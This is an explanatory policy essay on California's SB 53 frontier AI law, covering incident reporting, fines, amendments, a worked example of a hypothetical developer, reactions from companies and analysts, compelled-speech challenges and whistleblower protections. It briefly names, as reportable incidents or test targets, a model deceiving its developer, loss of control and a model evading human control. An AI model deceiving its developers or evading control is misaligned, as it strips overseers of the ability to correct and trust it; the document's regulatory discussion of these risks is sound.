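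A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to tell OES when it happened, why it qualifies, what occurred and whether it involved internal use. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours. The trade groups thought 15 days might be too short for a proper investigation, but a developer can amend its report when it learns more. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public may also report incidents, but OES is only required to review reports from developers.

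### Fines, federal rules and yearly summaries

The attorney general can seek a fine from a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than a day's sales for a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue. Under SB 1047, a first offense involving a model that cost $100 million to train could have brought a penalty of up to $10 million. SB 53 doesn't define a violation, so a judge may have to decide whether a company that ignores its framework for a month has committed one violation or many.

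SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic reports, disclose incidents and avoid misleading statements, but its penalty clause doesn't cover them, so they face no fine under the law if they don't comply.

Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, so customers, rivals and victims cannot enforce the disclosure rules. Employees can sue over retaliation. SB 53 also leaves other laws in place, so an injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence claim and might cite a company's failure to follow its framework as evidence of carelessness. Giving one official sole control over the fines protects companies from opportunistic lawsuits, but it makes enforcement of the disclosure rules depend on that official's interest and budget. Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) recorded an estimate by California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, that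 it would need about $2 million a year and eight staff. That estimate included reviewing incident reports, which the final text assigned to OES.

SB 53 tries to avoid making companies report the same incident twice. If OES decides that a federal law, regulation or guidance document has incident-reporting standards at least as strict as California's, a developer can declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, even if it then sends California no incident reports. A developer that makes this declaration and fails to meet the federal standard violates California law, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on it. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) called this "cooperative AI federalism". The arrangement covers only incident reports, so a developer would still need its framework and transparency reports. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it overrides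 any rule on catastrophic risk from frontier developers that a Californian city or county has adopted since the start of 2025.

From January 1, 2027, OES must send the governor and legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Both must combine the information and remove names. Anonymity protects employees and may encourage companies to be frank, but it avoids the public pressure that named polluters faced under the Toxics Release Inventory. Officials may share individual reports with other agencies, the legislature or the federal government after considering the risks to security and trade secrets.

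### What changed between July and September

SB 53 started as a smaller bill. When the state Senate passed it by 37 votes to none in May 2025, it dealt with employees who report dangers and with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster that remains in the law. Senator Scott Wiener added the disclosure requirements on July 8, three weeks after the final report from Bommasani and colleagues. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* called the bill "a work in progress". A week later he agreed to strengthen it with amendments from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September 5 he had dropped several of these amendments and softened much of the rest. The Assembly passed the final version by 45 votes to 7 on September 12.

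| | Draft with the July amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Assessments of internal use | Published | Summarized for the state in confidence |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable after death, injury or property damage | Reportable after death or bodily injury |
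| A model deceiving its developer | Reportable outside a test for it | Also has to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model first reaching the company's own danger threshold | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Reasons for releasing a model | Published, with the limits of the tests | Not required |
| Largest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can update the definition of a large developer | Attorney general | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

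The audits were the most important loss. An independent auditor would have had whatever access it reasonably needed to judge whether a developer had substantially followed its safety plan, and would have sent a summary to the attorney general. The auditor would also have reported any passage of the plan too vague to judge compliance against, and nothing in the final law replaces that check.

In July, the Assembly committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams and concluded that the bill's aims would "necessarily require third-party verification". In September, the same committee explained that Wiener had narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The opponents did have an argument, since few firms could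 audit a frontier developer in 2025 and they had no agreed standards to use. But the July draft allowed more than four years for such firms to develop, and a definite date might have given people a reason to start them.

The cuts also removed much of what Ball and Kokotajlo had proposed in October 2024. They wanted developers to announce new capabilities publicly, and the July draft would have required a developer to tell the state privately when a model first reached a danger threshold. The draft would also have required developers to publish their reasons for releasing a model, similar to the safety case Ball and Kokotajlo proposed. The final law requires only summaries of the tests and a general account of how the company makes release decisions. The bill never included their proposal that developers publish the goals they train their models to follow. It kept the protection they proposed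 for employees, though Wiener removed contractors from it.

Other changes made the bill stricter. The July amendments had lowered the casualty figure in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50, and the final law kept that change. Wiener also made the central obligation more explicit. The July draft required developers to "implement" their safety plans. The enacted text adds that they must "comply with" them and lists failure to do so as grounds for a fine.

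The potential fines for small mistakes also rose. The bill's July version capped the fine for an unknowing and harmless violation at $10,000 and gave a developer 30 days to correct its first one. The final law has no such grace period, and its only limit on fines is $1 million. The trade groups called this excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. Because the fine must depend on severity, a court is unlikely to impose close to the maximum for a late form, but a grace period for harmless mistakes would have done the public very little harm.

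The shift from the attorney general to the Department of Technology may matter more over time. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the department can only recommend new definitions, and the legislature must adopt them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law will not cover those models until legislators vote to change it.

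### One developer, from training to an incident

Suppose a startup called Tamarack earned $300 million in 2025. In March 2026, it begins training a model that will use 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier developer. It must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and let the employees who manage such risks report concerns. It doesn't need a safety framework. When it releases the model in September, it must publish a page with the release date, languages, intended uses and other basic facts, but it doesn't have to publish the results of its tests of whether the model could help someone build weapons.

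Tamarack's revenue jumps to $700 million in 2026. On January 1, 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer, with no grace period. In its new framework, Tamarack promises that outside biologists will test the safeguards on any model that might help a novice make a biological weapon, and that it will not release the model until they have finished. That spring, its engineers start using a more powerful model inside the company. Tamarack assesses the risks and includes a summary in its next quarterly submission to OES, but the public is not told about the model or the assessment.

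Then a rival announces a better product. Tamarack releases its own on June 1 without waiting for the biologists' tests, and its transparency report states that the biologists completed them. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million each for the broken promise and the false statement. If Tamarack had deleted the promise on May 31, told the truth in its report, and published the new framework with a justification by June 30, it probably would not have broken any law.

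On July 10, thieves copy the model's weights. Nobody is hurt, so Tamarack doesn't have to tell the state. In August, criminals use the stolen copy to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Tamarack learns of the connection on August 20 and has until September 4 to report it to OES. If it learns that the criminals are about to attack another hospital, it has 24 hours to warn the police or another suitable authority.

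If Tamarack doesn't report the theft, it could be fined another $1 million. If a court counts each of its three failures as a single violation, the fines could total $3 million, about a day and a half of its 2026 revenue. If Tamarack does report the theft, OES will include the incident in its next yearly summary without naming the company.

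## How analysts, investors and AI companies received SB 53

SB 53 met much less resistance than SB 1047 had. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized the positions on the bill in September 2025, it named one frontier developer in favor, Anthropic, and none against. Two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless Wiener amended it.

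On September 29, the day Newsom signed SB 53, the trade group NetChoice asked him to veto five other bills. The group had expected SB 1047 to end open-source AI development. Lilly (2025) made the veto request on its behalf in *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* and called two of the five bills "more of the same" after SB 1047.

Some of the law's remaining critics disliked compulsory disclosure. Others mainly objected to a state imposing it, and could accept similar rules from Congress.

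### Market-oriented support

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* made the clearest free-market case for SB 53. The foundation, which promotes libertarian principles, called the law a better first step than SB 1047 because it relies on disclosure and incident reports instead of technical standards or approval before release. Developers can still experiment, and lawmakers get information they can use to write more precise rules later. Bommasani and colleagues had argued much the same, but the case means more coming from an organization that usually opposes new regulation.

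The foundation had two reservations. It thought the threshold of 10^26 computing operations would become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. It estimated that the computing needed often halves every 16 months. At that rate, a model as good as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth as many in four years, and the law would not cover it while still covering older, less efficient models.

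The foundation also feared that reporting would become a formality. Companies must submit quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments even if nothing has changed. It warned that unless officials study the summaries and share what they learn, the result could be "bureaucratic sludge" that buries the real risks. It added that useless reports might push legislators toward heavier rules. People who dislike regulation therefore also have a reason to want useful reports.

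Dean Ball advised the White House on AI for part of 2025 before joining the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, he correctly predicted, with about 75 percent confidence, that SB 53 would become law by the end of September. He doubted it would do much for public trust, since few Americans were asking for disclosures about biological risks, but he said "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing." Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025) quotes him calling SB 53 and a similar New York bill "technically sophisticated" and says he found them mostly realistic about what developers could do.

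Three days after Newsom signed the law, Ball published his own federal proposal in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. In 2024 he had objected that SB 1047 went further than the known facts supported. He now wrote that there was enough real-world evidence that frontier models could help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology to justify "modest policy action". He still expected detailed safety rules to cause more problems than they solved. He thought that requiring developers to assess the risks themselves and publish their methods would not burden them much, because most already wrote such documents.

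Ball said this part of his proposal built on California's law, but he would choose which companies it covers by their research spending, as he and Ramakrishnan had suggested, instead of their revenue. His example was Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research and plans to sell nothing until it has built an AI far beyond human ability. Ball also wanted developers of widely used models to publish how they intend their models to behave, a measure he and Kokotajlo had proposed in 2024 and California had left out.

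In return, states would lose the power for three years to pass certain kinds of AI law, including disclosure mandates. Ball therefore approved of most of what California required while trying to stop other states from writing their own versions.

### Objections to California making the rules

Ball was concerned about the number of state bills. In *What's Up With the States?* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025), he counted more than 1,000 AI bills introduced that year. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the market-oriented R Street Institute, took the same concern to Congress while SB 53 awaited Newsom's decision. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), he asked Congress to override state regulation of frontier models. He argued that such rules affect companies and customers far outside the state, and that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified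 information needed to judge the risks. He wanted a federal center for AI standards to oversee frontier safety instead.

Thierer did not reject disclosure, however. He told Congress that it could consider "light-touch" federal rules on AI safety, which might include transparency requirements. This was well short of endorsing the contents of SB 53, but it meant that his main objection was about who should regulate AI.

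The case against a patchwork of state laws is weaker for disclosure than for most AI regulation. A developer may have to build two versions of its product if two states require different safeguards, but it can often publish one document that satisfies both states' reporting rules. Each law does add definitions and deadlines. The Reason Foundation pointed out that California used computing power and revenue to decide which companies to cover, while New York's bill added training costs and a Michigan bill left out computing power. It wanted states to align their definitions and suggested that SB 53 might serve as the model.

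Critics of state regulation also had no federal law to offer in its place. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that summer against a ban on state AI laws. According to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025), President Trump then drafted an executive order that called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law" and threatened the funding of states with such laws. He signed an order against state AI regulation in December. The White House later outlined the legislation it wanted from Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* welcomed the outline but objected that it lacked transparency requirements for frontier developers, and urged Congress to adopt national ones soon.

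### Objections to disclosure itself

R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* opens by criticizing the contents of SB 53, warning that detailed transparency reports "could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities" and that compliance could be a heavy burden. The columnist then revealed that ChatGPT had written most of the passage, and said he could not fault its summary. He argued that government should regulate AI "as little as possible", because skilled people work for AI companies and regulators get the "B-team".

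That is a better argument against licensing than against SB 53, which lets a company's own engineers choose its precautions. The worry about trade secrets is more relevant, but the law allows developers to redact them. A rival might still learn something from an honest account of which dangers a company tests for, though it would learn much more from the model itself, which the company sells.

Others shared the column's complaint about paperwork. In *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025), a policy analyst for the Chamber of Progress objects that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". This is true, and deliberate, because it lets the state fine a company for concealment without waiting for a disaster. The drawback is that the attorney general could fine a careful company for a missing form while a careless one files a nearly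 empty framework on time.

Hartley (2026), in *AI regulation is coming to your state*, went further and argued for waiting. He called California's rules a "sprawling disclosure regime" that regulates AI as a category instead of addressing particular harms, most of which he thought existing law already covered. He included California's separate laws on training data and companion chatbots in that regime. He wrote that today's AI is probably the least dangerous that will ever exist, so policymakers can watch how the risks develop before they act.

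A safety advocate could accept Hartley's premise and conclude the opposite. If models are going to become more dangerous, the state should learn to collect and read safety reports before it urgently needs them. Watching how the risks develop also requires information from the companies. Hartley's argument is therefore stronger against rules that specify a model's design than against a requirement to publish test results.

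### Andreessen Horowitz's alternative

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, had fought SB 1047. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, granted that SB 53 made some thoughtful allowances for startups. But *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes his complaint that the law erred "by regulating how the technology is developed". He thought this could squeeze out startups and entrench the largest companies.

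In January, the firm had stated the principle behind this complaint. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, noted that no single law governs how companies build computers, but anyone who commits a crime with one is liable. SB 53 affects development somewhat, but it lets developers choose their own safety procedures. A law confined to harmful uses would do little about a model that escapes control inside the laboratory before anyone else has used it.

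Andreessen Horowitz had already proposed its own disclosure scheme. According to Axios' *Little Tech counters AI transparency mandates* (2025), the firm released it in April 2025 in response to mandates it considered unconstitutional and especially harmful to startups. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault described a short fact sheet, similar to a nutrition label, that developers would publish with each new base model. Startups that only adapt someone else's model would be exempt. The sheet would list the location of the developer's headquarters along with the facts in the table below.

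a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* revised the list and proposed it as a national standard. The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* places the roadmap's release in the week after Trump signed his December order.

| Information to publish | a16z, April 2025 | a16z, December 2025 | SB 53, smaller frontier developers | SB 53, large frontier developers |
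|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supported languages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terms or restrictions on use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses and kinds of output | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Period the training data covers | Latest date only | Yes | No | No |
| Scores on standard tests | Possibly | No | No | No |
| Results of catastrophic-risk tests | No | No | No | Yes |
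| Safety framework | No | No | No | Yes |

By December, the firm was asking Congress to require public disclosure of nearly the same facts that SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to disclose. Most of the disclosure rules it still opposed applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which most people would not call startups.

The fact sheet would help someone choose a chatbot, but it doesn't cover catastrophic risk. The roadmap suggests that a federal office could assess that risk by testing models for their usefulness in weapons attacks and their ability to evade human control. Officials would gather evidence directly, which SB 53 doesn't provide for. But the public would learn less from the companies, and the firm left open whether developers would have to hand over unreleased models.

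### Compelled speech

Perault also argued that many disclosure mandates violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. American courts apply this protection to companies. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) that whether a disclosure law survives a constitutional challenge depends heavily on which test the judge applies.

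The test most favorable to the state comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertising. It allows a government to make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement serves a substantial public interest and isn't unduly burdensome. *Central Hudson*, another commercial speech case, set a stricter test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. If a judge decides the speech is not commercial, the law normally faces strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive.

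The Supreme Court made *Zauderer* harder to use in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required pregnancy centers, many of which oppose abortion, to tell clients about state services, among other things. The court refused to apply *Zauderer*'s lenient test because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies have since argued that a required statement can be factual and still too controversial to compel.

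*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is a closer parallel for AI. California required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, decided that these reports were not commercial speech and blocked the requirement under strict scrutiny. But it suggested that a state could make a company publish its existing moderation policies. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a law that made online services report on dangers to children, because the law required them to "opine" on the risk. Perault noted that the ruling applied even to reports that only the government would see.

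Courts have allowed some mandatory health warnings and blocked others. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit let a city require shops to warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket. Later rulings blocked cancer warnings for acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger.

The first major test for AI came from a separate Californian law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether any of it is copyrighted. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, were already working to comply, according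 to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Bernal concluded that the law's disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He found it hard to believe that no customer could use the information. A customer might reasonably want to know, for instance, whether a developer had trained a model on medical data.

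But Bernal applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has mostly reserved *Zauderer* for misleading advertising. He also thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once the two sides had produced more evidence. xAI appealed, calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). California replied in July that AB 2013 concerned "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute supported the state and asked the court to review factual disclosure laws leniently.

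Some parts of SB 53 would probably survive a court challenge better than others. Release dates and supported languages are plain facts, and a safety framework resembles the existing policies that the *X Corp.* judges thought a state could make companies publish. The summary of catastrophic-risk assessments is more vulnerable, because a company has to characterize a danger that experts dispute. But large developers set their own danger thresholds and summarize assessments made under their own frameworks, so they don't have to adopt California's opinion of the risk. They may also redact trade secrets, which should make a complaint like xAI's harder to bring.

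California might have more trouble showing that SB 53 concerns commercial speech. Bernal relied on what customers would learn about a product, whereas SB 53 is meant largely to protect people who may never buy one. The state could reply that business customers also want to avoid a supplier whose model might cause a catastrophe. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and, where possible, to tie each disclosure to a product. Following this advice would make a law easier to defend in court, but following it too far would reduce the law to something like Andreessen Horowitz's fact sheet.

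### What the developers wanted

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final votes. According to Albergotti's summary, it said the law would formalize what it and other developers already did, and that without such a law companies might put growth ahead of safety and openness. Anthropic preferred a federal law to separate state ones, but said AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

On August 11, according to Transformer, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The European code requires safety frameworks and model documentation but doesn't require companies to publish them in full. OpenAI's proposal would therefore have kept much of the paperwork but let companies publish less of it.

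AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thought OpenAI's talk of harmonizing laws was disingenuous because the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected that it just wanted fewer bills.

OpenAI also warned lawmakers that they might create the "CEQA of AI innovation". The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 looked like a simple requirement to consider environmental damage, but it led to long legal battles that have delayed housing and much else. The comparison is a fair warning about how laws can grow, though California would have to amend SB 53 considerably before it worked like CEQA. Opponents of a building project can sue under CEQA to delay it, while only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, and nobody can use that law to stop a model's release.

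The final law accepts federal substitutes only for its incident-reporting rules. OpenAI nevertheless said it was pleased that California had created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government". The New Republic reports that the company subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, for all documents about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI. In August 2026, OpenAI asked for a stronger California law.

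In July, Wiener wrote to Meta, Google and OpenAI asking for their views on SB 53. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it "a positive step" toward balanced regulation. Project Liberty reports that most industry executives stayed neutral and did not oppose the bill publicly. The Assembly committee did not list Google, Microsoft or xAI among the bill's supporters or opponents, and xAI sued over the training-data law, not SB 53.

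AI companies' public neutrality probably makes the industry look more content than it was. Transformer heard that companies were complaining mostly inside Wiener's office, about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and conflicting state laws. Lima-Strong notes that the CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, whose members include some of the big developers, still called for a veto. Meta had also started a political fund in California to discourage AI regulation, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman were backing another with the same aim, Leading the Future.

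### Cheap compliance or an advantage over rivals

The companies may have accepted SB 53 because it required little they weren't already doing. Most large developers published safety policies and system cards, though not consistently, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener described the bill as writing voluntary commitments into law. The fines are tiny compared with the companies' revenues. Once Wiener had dropped the audits, the damage to a developer's reputation from publicly campaigning against the bill might have outweighed the expense of complying with it.

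Market-oriented critics suspected a self-interested motive. Hartley calls regulatory complexity "a subsidy to incumbents", because companies that already employ many lawyers can handle it and their challengers can't. If a disclosure law costs every company $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02 percent of it on compliance, while a startup with $20 million spends 10 percent. Perault added that penalties for mistakes make disclosure expensive even for a company with nothing to hide, because someone has to check every statement.

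This objection would be serious if SB 53 covered everyone, but the law leaves out most startups and reserves its heavier duties for large frontier developers. Even if those duties cost $10 million a year, that would be at most 2 percent of a large frontier developer's revenue. SB 53 would not normally apply to the startup in Hartley's example, which sells a customer-service tool, though the example may be a good argument against other state AI laws.

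The lobbying also doesn't fit the theory very well, because a large company hoping to burden small rivals should want the law to cover them. But Wiener raised the revenue threshold in response to his opponents, and Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* also exempted startups. The best evidence for the theory is the trade groups' complaint that SB 53 wouldn't cover small companies. The groups may have been sincere about the danger, but extending the law would have burdened the smaller firms that Andreessen Horowitz wanted to protect.

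A company might also hope to gain an advantage over other large developers. Anthropic already tested and documented its models in detail, so a law that forced its rivals to do the same would raise their costs more than its own. Wiener's office promised a "level playing field". This helps to explain why Anthropic endorsed the bill rather than just accepting it, but the advantage is small because SB 53 sets no minimum standard, and a rival can publish a framework that commits it to little and follow it cheaply. The advantage is also hard to call unfair, since the same rule would stop a company from winning customers by quietly skipping tests it had promised.

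The low cost of codifying existing practices therefore explains the large developers' acceptance of SB 53 better than a plan to crush startups does. Many of them also hoped that a mild Californian law would lead to a single federal one. The warning that regulation would favor incumbents could still prove right if legislators lower the thresholds, or if many states pass laws with different definitions and deadlines. The cost of complying with all those laws would burden a young company that has just passed $500 million in annual revenue sooner than it would burden Google.

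The table includes two groups that are easy to overlook in the debate among companies. Child-safety and civil-society groups backed the law in Encode AI's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025). Some safety advocates thought the law too weak, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes that argument.

| Who | Position on SB 53 | Main reason |
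|---|---|---|
| Reason Foundation | Supported, with reservations | Disclosure informs lawmakers and leaves room to experiment |
| Dean Ball | Approved of most of it; wanted a federal version | Real evidence of risk and a modest burden |
| Adam Thierer | Opposed state rules for frontier models; open to federal disclosure | States lack expertise and shouldn't govern a national market |
| R Street Institute columnist | Critical | Paperwork, trade secrets and distrust of regulators |
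| Jon Hartley | Critical of California's AI disclosure laws generally | Existing law covers most harms; complexity helps incumbents |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Critical | Regulates development and may hurt startups |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Punishes missing paperwork instead of harm |
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, CCIA | Opposed unless amended; CCIA later sought a veto | Excessive fines, and small developers left out |
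| Anthropic | Endorsed | Makes existing practice binding on its rivals too |
| OpenAI | Lobbied to change it, then accepted it | Wanted federal or European compliance to count |
| Meta | Accepted | Called it a step toward balanced regulation |
| Google | Apparently neutral | Gave no prominent public reason |
| Microsoft, xAI | Not among the supporters or opponents the Assembly committee named | xAI fought the training-data law instead |
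| Encode AI and allied groups | Supported | Wanted protections that lawmakers never adopted for social media |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Thought it too weak for a federal standard | No audits or minimum safety standard |

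## Protection for employees who report dangers, 2024 to 2026

Most of SB 53 relies on companies to tell the truth about themselves, and its employee provisions are meant for cases in which they don't. By late 2024, the idea of protecting employees who report dangers had gained support from both sides of the SB 1047 dispute, largely because of what people had learned that spring about OpenAI's treatment of departing staff.

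### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and AIWI, an initiative that supports AI whistleblowers, puts the shares he risked at nearly $2 million.

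Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he had not known about the provision but should have, and that it embarrassed him. Never having used the provision is only a partial defense, because the threat could keep people quiet without being carried out.

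OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not cancel their shares if they spoke out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that it also released most of them from the ban on criticism, except where the company had also promised not to criticize them. That exception doesn't quite match what a spokesperson was saying by August, that OpenAI had voided the ban for all current and former employees (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024).

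On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on risk-related criticism, to set up a way for employees to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to allow open criticism as long as it didn't reveal trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

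OpenAI whistleblowers then complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has rules against agreements that discourage people from taking concerns to regulators. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a July 1 letter asking the commission to enforce those rules aggressively. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, obtained a copy of the letter. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on August 1 that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures. OpenAI answered that its policy let employees raise issues with any government agency.

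### Dangers that break no law

The open letter also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, while much of what worried the signatories was legal. Better exit agreements would not have solved this problem.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, forbids employers to retaliate against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. Suppose that in 2024 a tester found that an unreleased model gave novices real help in growing a pathogen, and that her company planned to release it anyway. Section 1102.5 would have protected her if she had told the state that the company was cheating on its payroll taxes, but she might have had no protection for reporting the pathogen risk, because she might not have been able to name a law that the release would break.

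SB 53 closes part of this gap. Any employee who tells the authorities that a large frontier developer has lied about its tests or violated its safety framework is reporting illegal conduct, so section 1102.5 applies. That section does not help an employee who thinks the framework itself is too weak. She needs a law that also protects warnings about danger. New York's general whistleblower law already covered reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that serious harm to a single person can be enough.

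### Why the idea appealed to people who distrust regulators

Dean Ball, who proposed whistleblower protection jointly with Kokotajlo in October 2024, told The Cognitive Revolution that the relation between a policy's intent and its results is "Shakespearean", and that rules very often worsen the problem they are meant to fix. A rule about how to test models can go wrong if the people who write it misunderstand models, but a rule against firing someone for warning the attorney general doesn't depend on any theory of what makes a model safe. This protection also fits Hayek's argument about knowledge, because the engineer on the spot decides what is worth reporting.

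Protecting whistleblowers doesn't require the state to write technical rules, but officials still need authority and expertise to act on a report. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing. Both would need outside experts to judge a technical warning.

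Someone who believes in freedom of contract could object to having these protections at all. Employees at frontier developers are highly paid adults with other job offers. If a company wants to buy their silence and they want to sell it, a law that cancels the bargain makes both sides worse off.

The usual reply is that the bargain affects other people. Suppose an employee's warning would have a 10 percent chance of preventing an accident that would cost strangers $1 billion. The warning is worth $100 million on average to those strangers, but they don't know they need it, so they can't bid for it. A company could buy the employee's silence for $2 million, and both parties would be content.

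OpenAI's agreement was also a poor example of free contracting. The company gave departing employees the agreement after they had earned the shares it put at risk, and forbade those who signed from mentioning it. New recruits could hardly have demanded higher pay in return for a term they had never heard of. A believer in free markets can object to such an agreement without wanting new regulation of AI.

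The trade-secret objection is harder to answer, because a company that cannot trust its staff will tell them less. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI supported SB 53 but explained the companies' concerns to the San Francisco Public Press. He said that if the law protects too many people, more of them will use it unfairly, and that companies reasonably want to keep their secrets and avoid public fights.

William Saunders, who signed the open letter, answers part of this objection in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He separates trade secrets, which a competitor could use to copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions or safety measures that give no competitive advantage. A warning that the company skipped a test belongs to the second group. When a warning needs trade secrets as evidence, the best answer is the private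 report to officials that Ball favored. SB 53 exempts employees' reports to the state from California's public records law.

Lawmakers accepted much of the companies' argument on this point. The open letter proposed that employees be able to go public as a last resort, but neither SB 53 nor the main federal bill expressly protects anyone who does.

### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) said that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage employees from going to the government.

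The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report three kinds of problem:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let somebody steal state-of-the-art AI.

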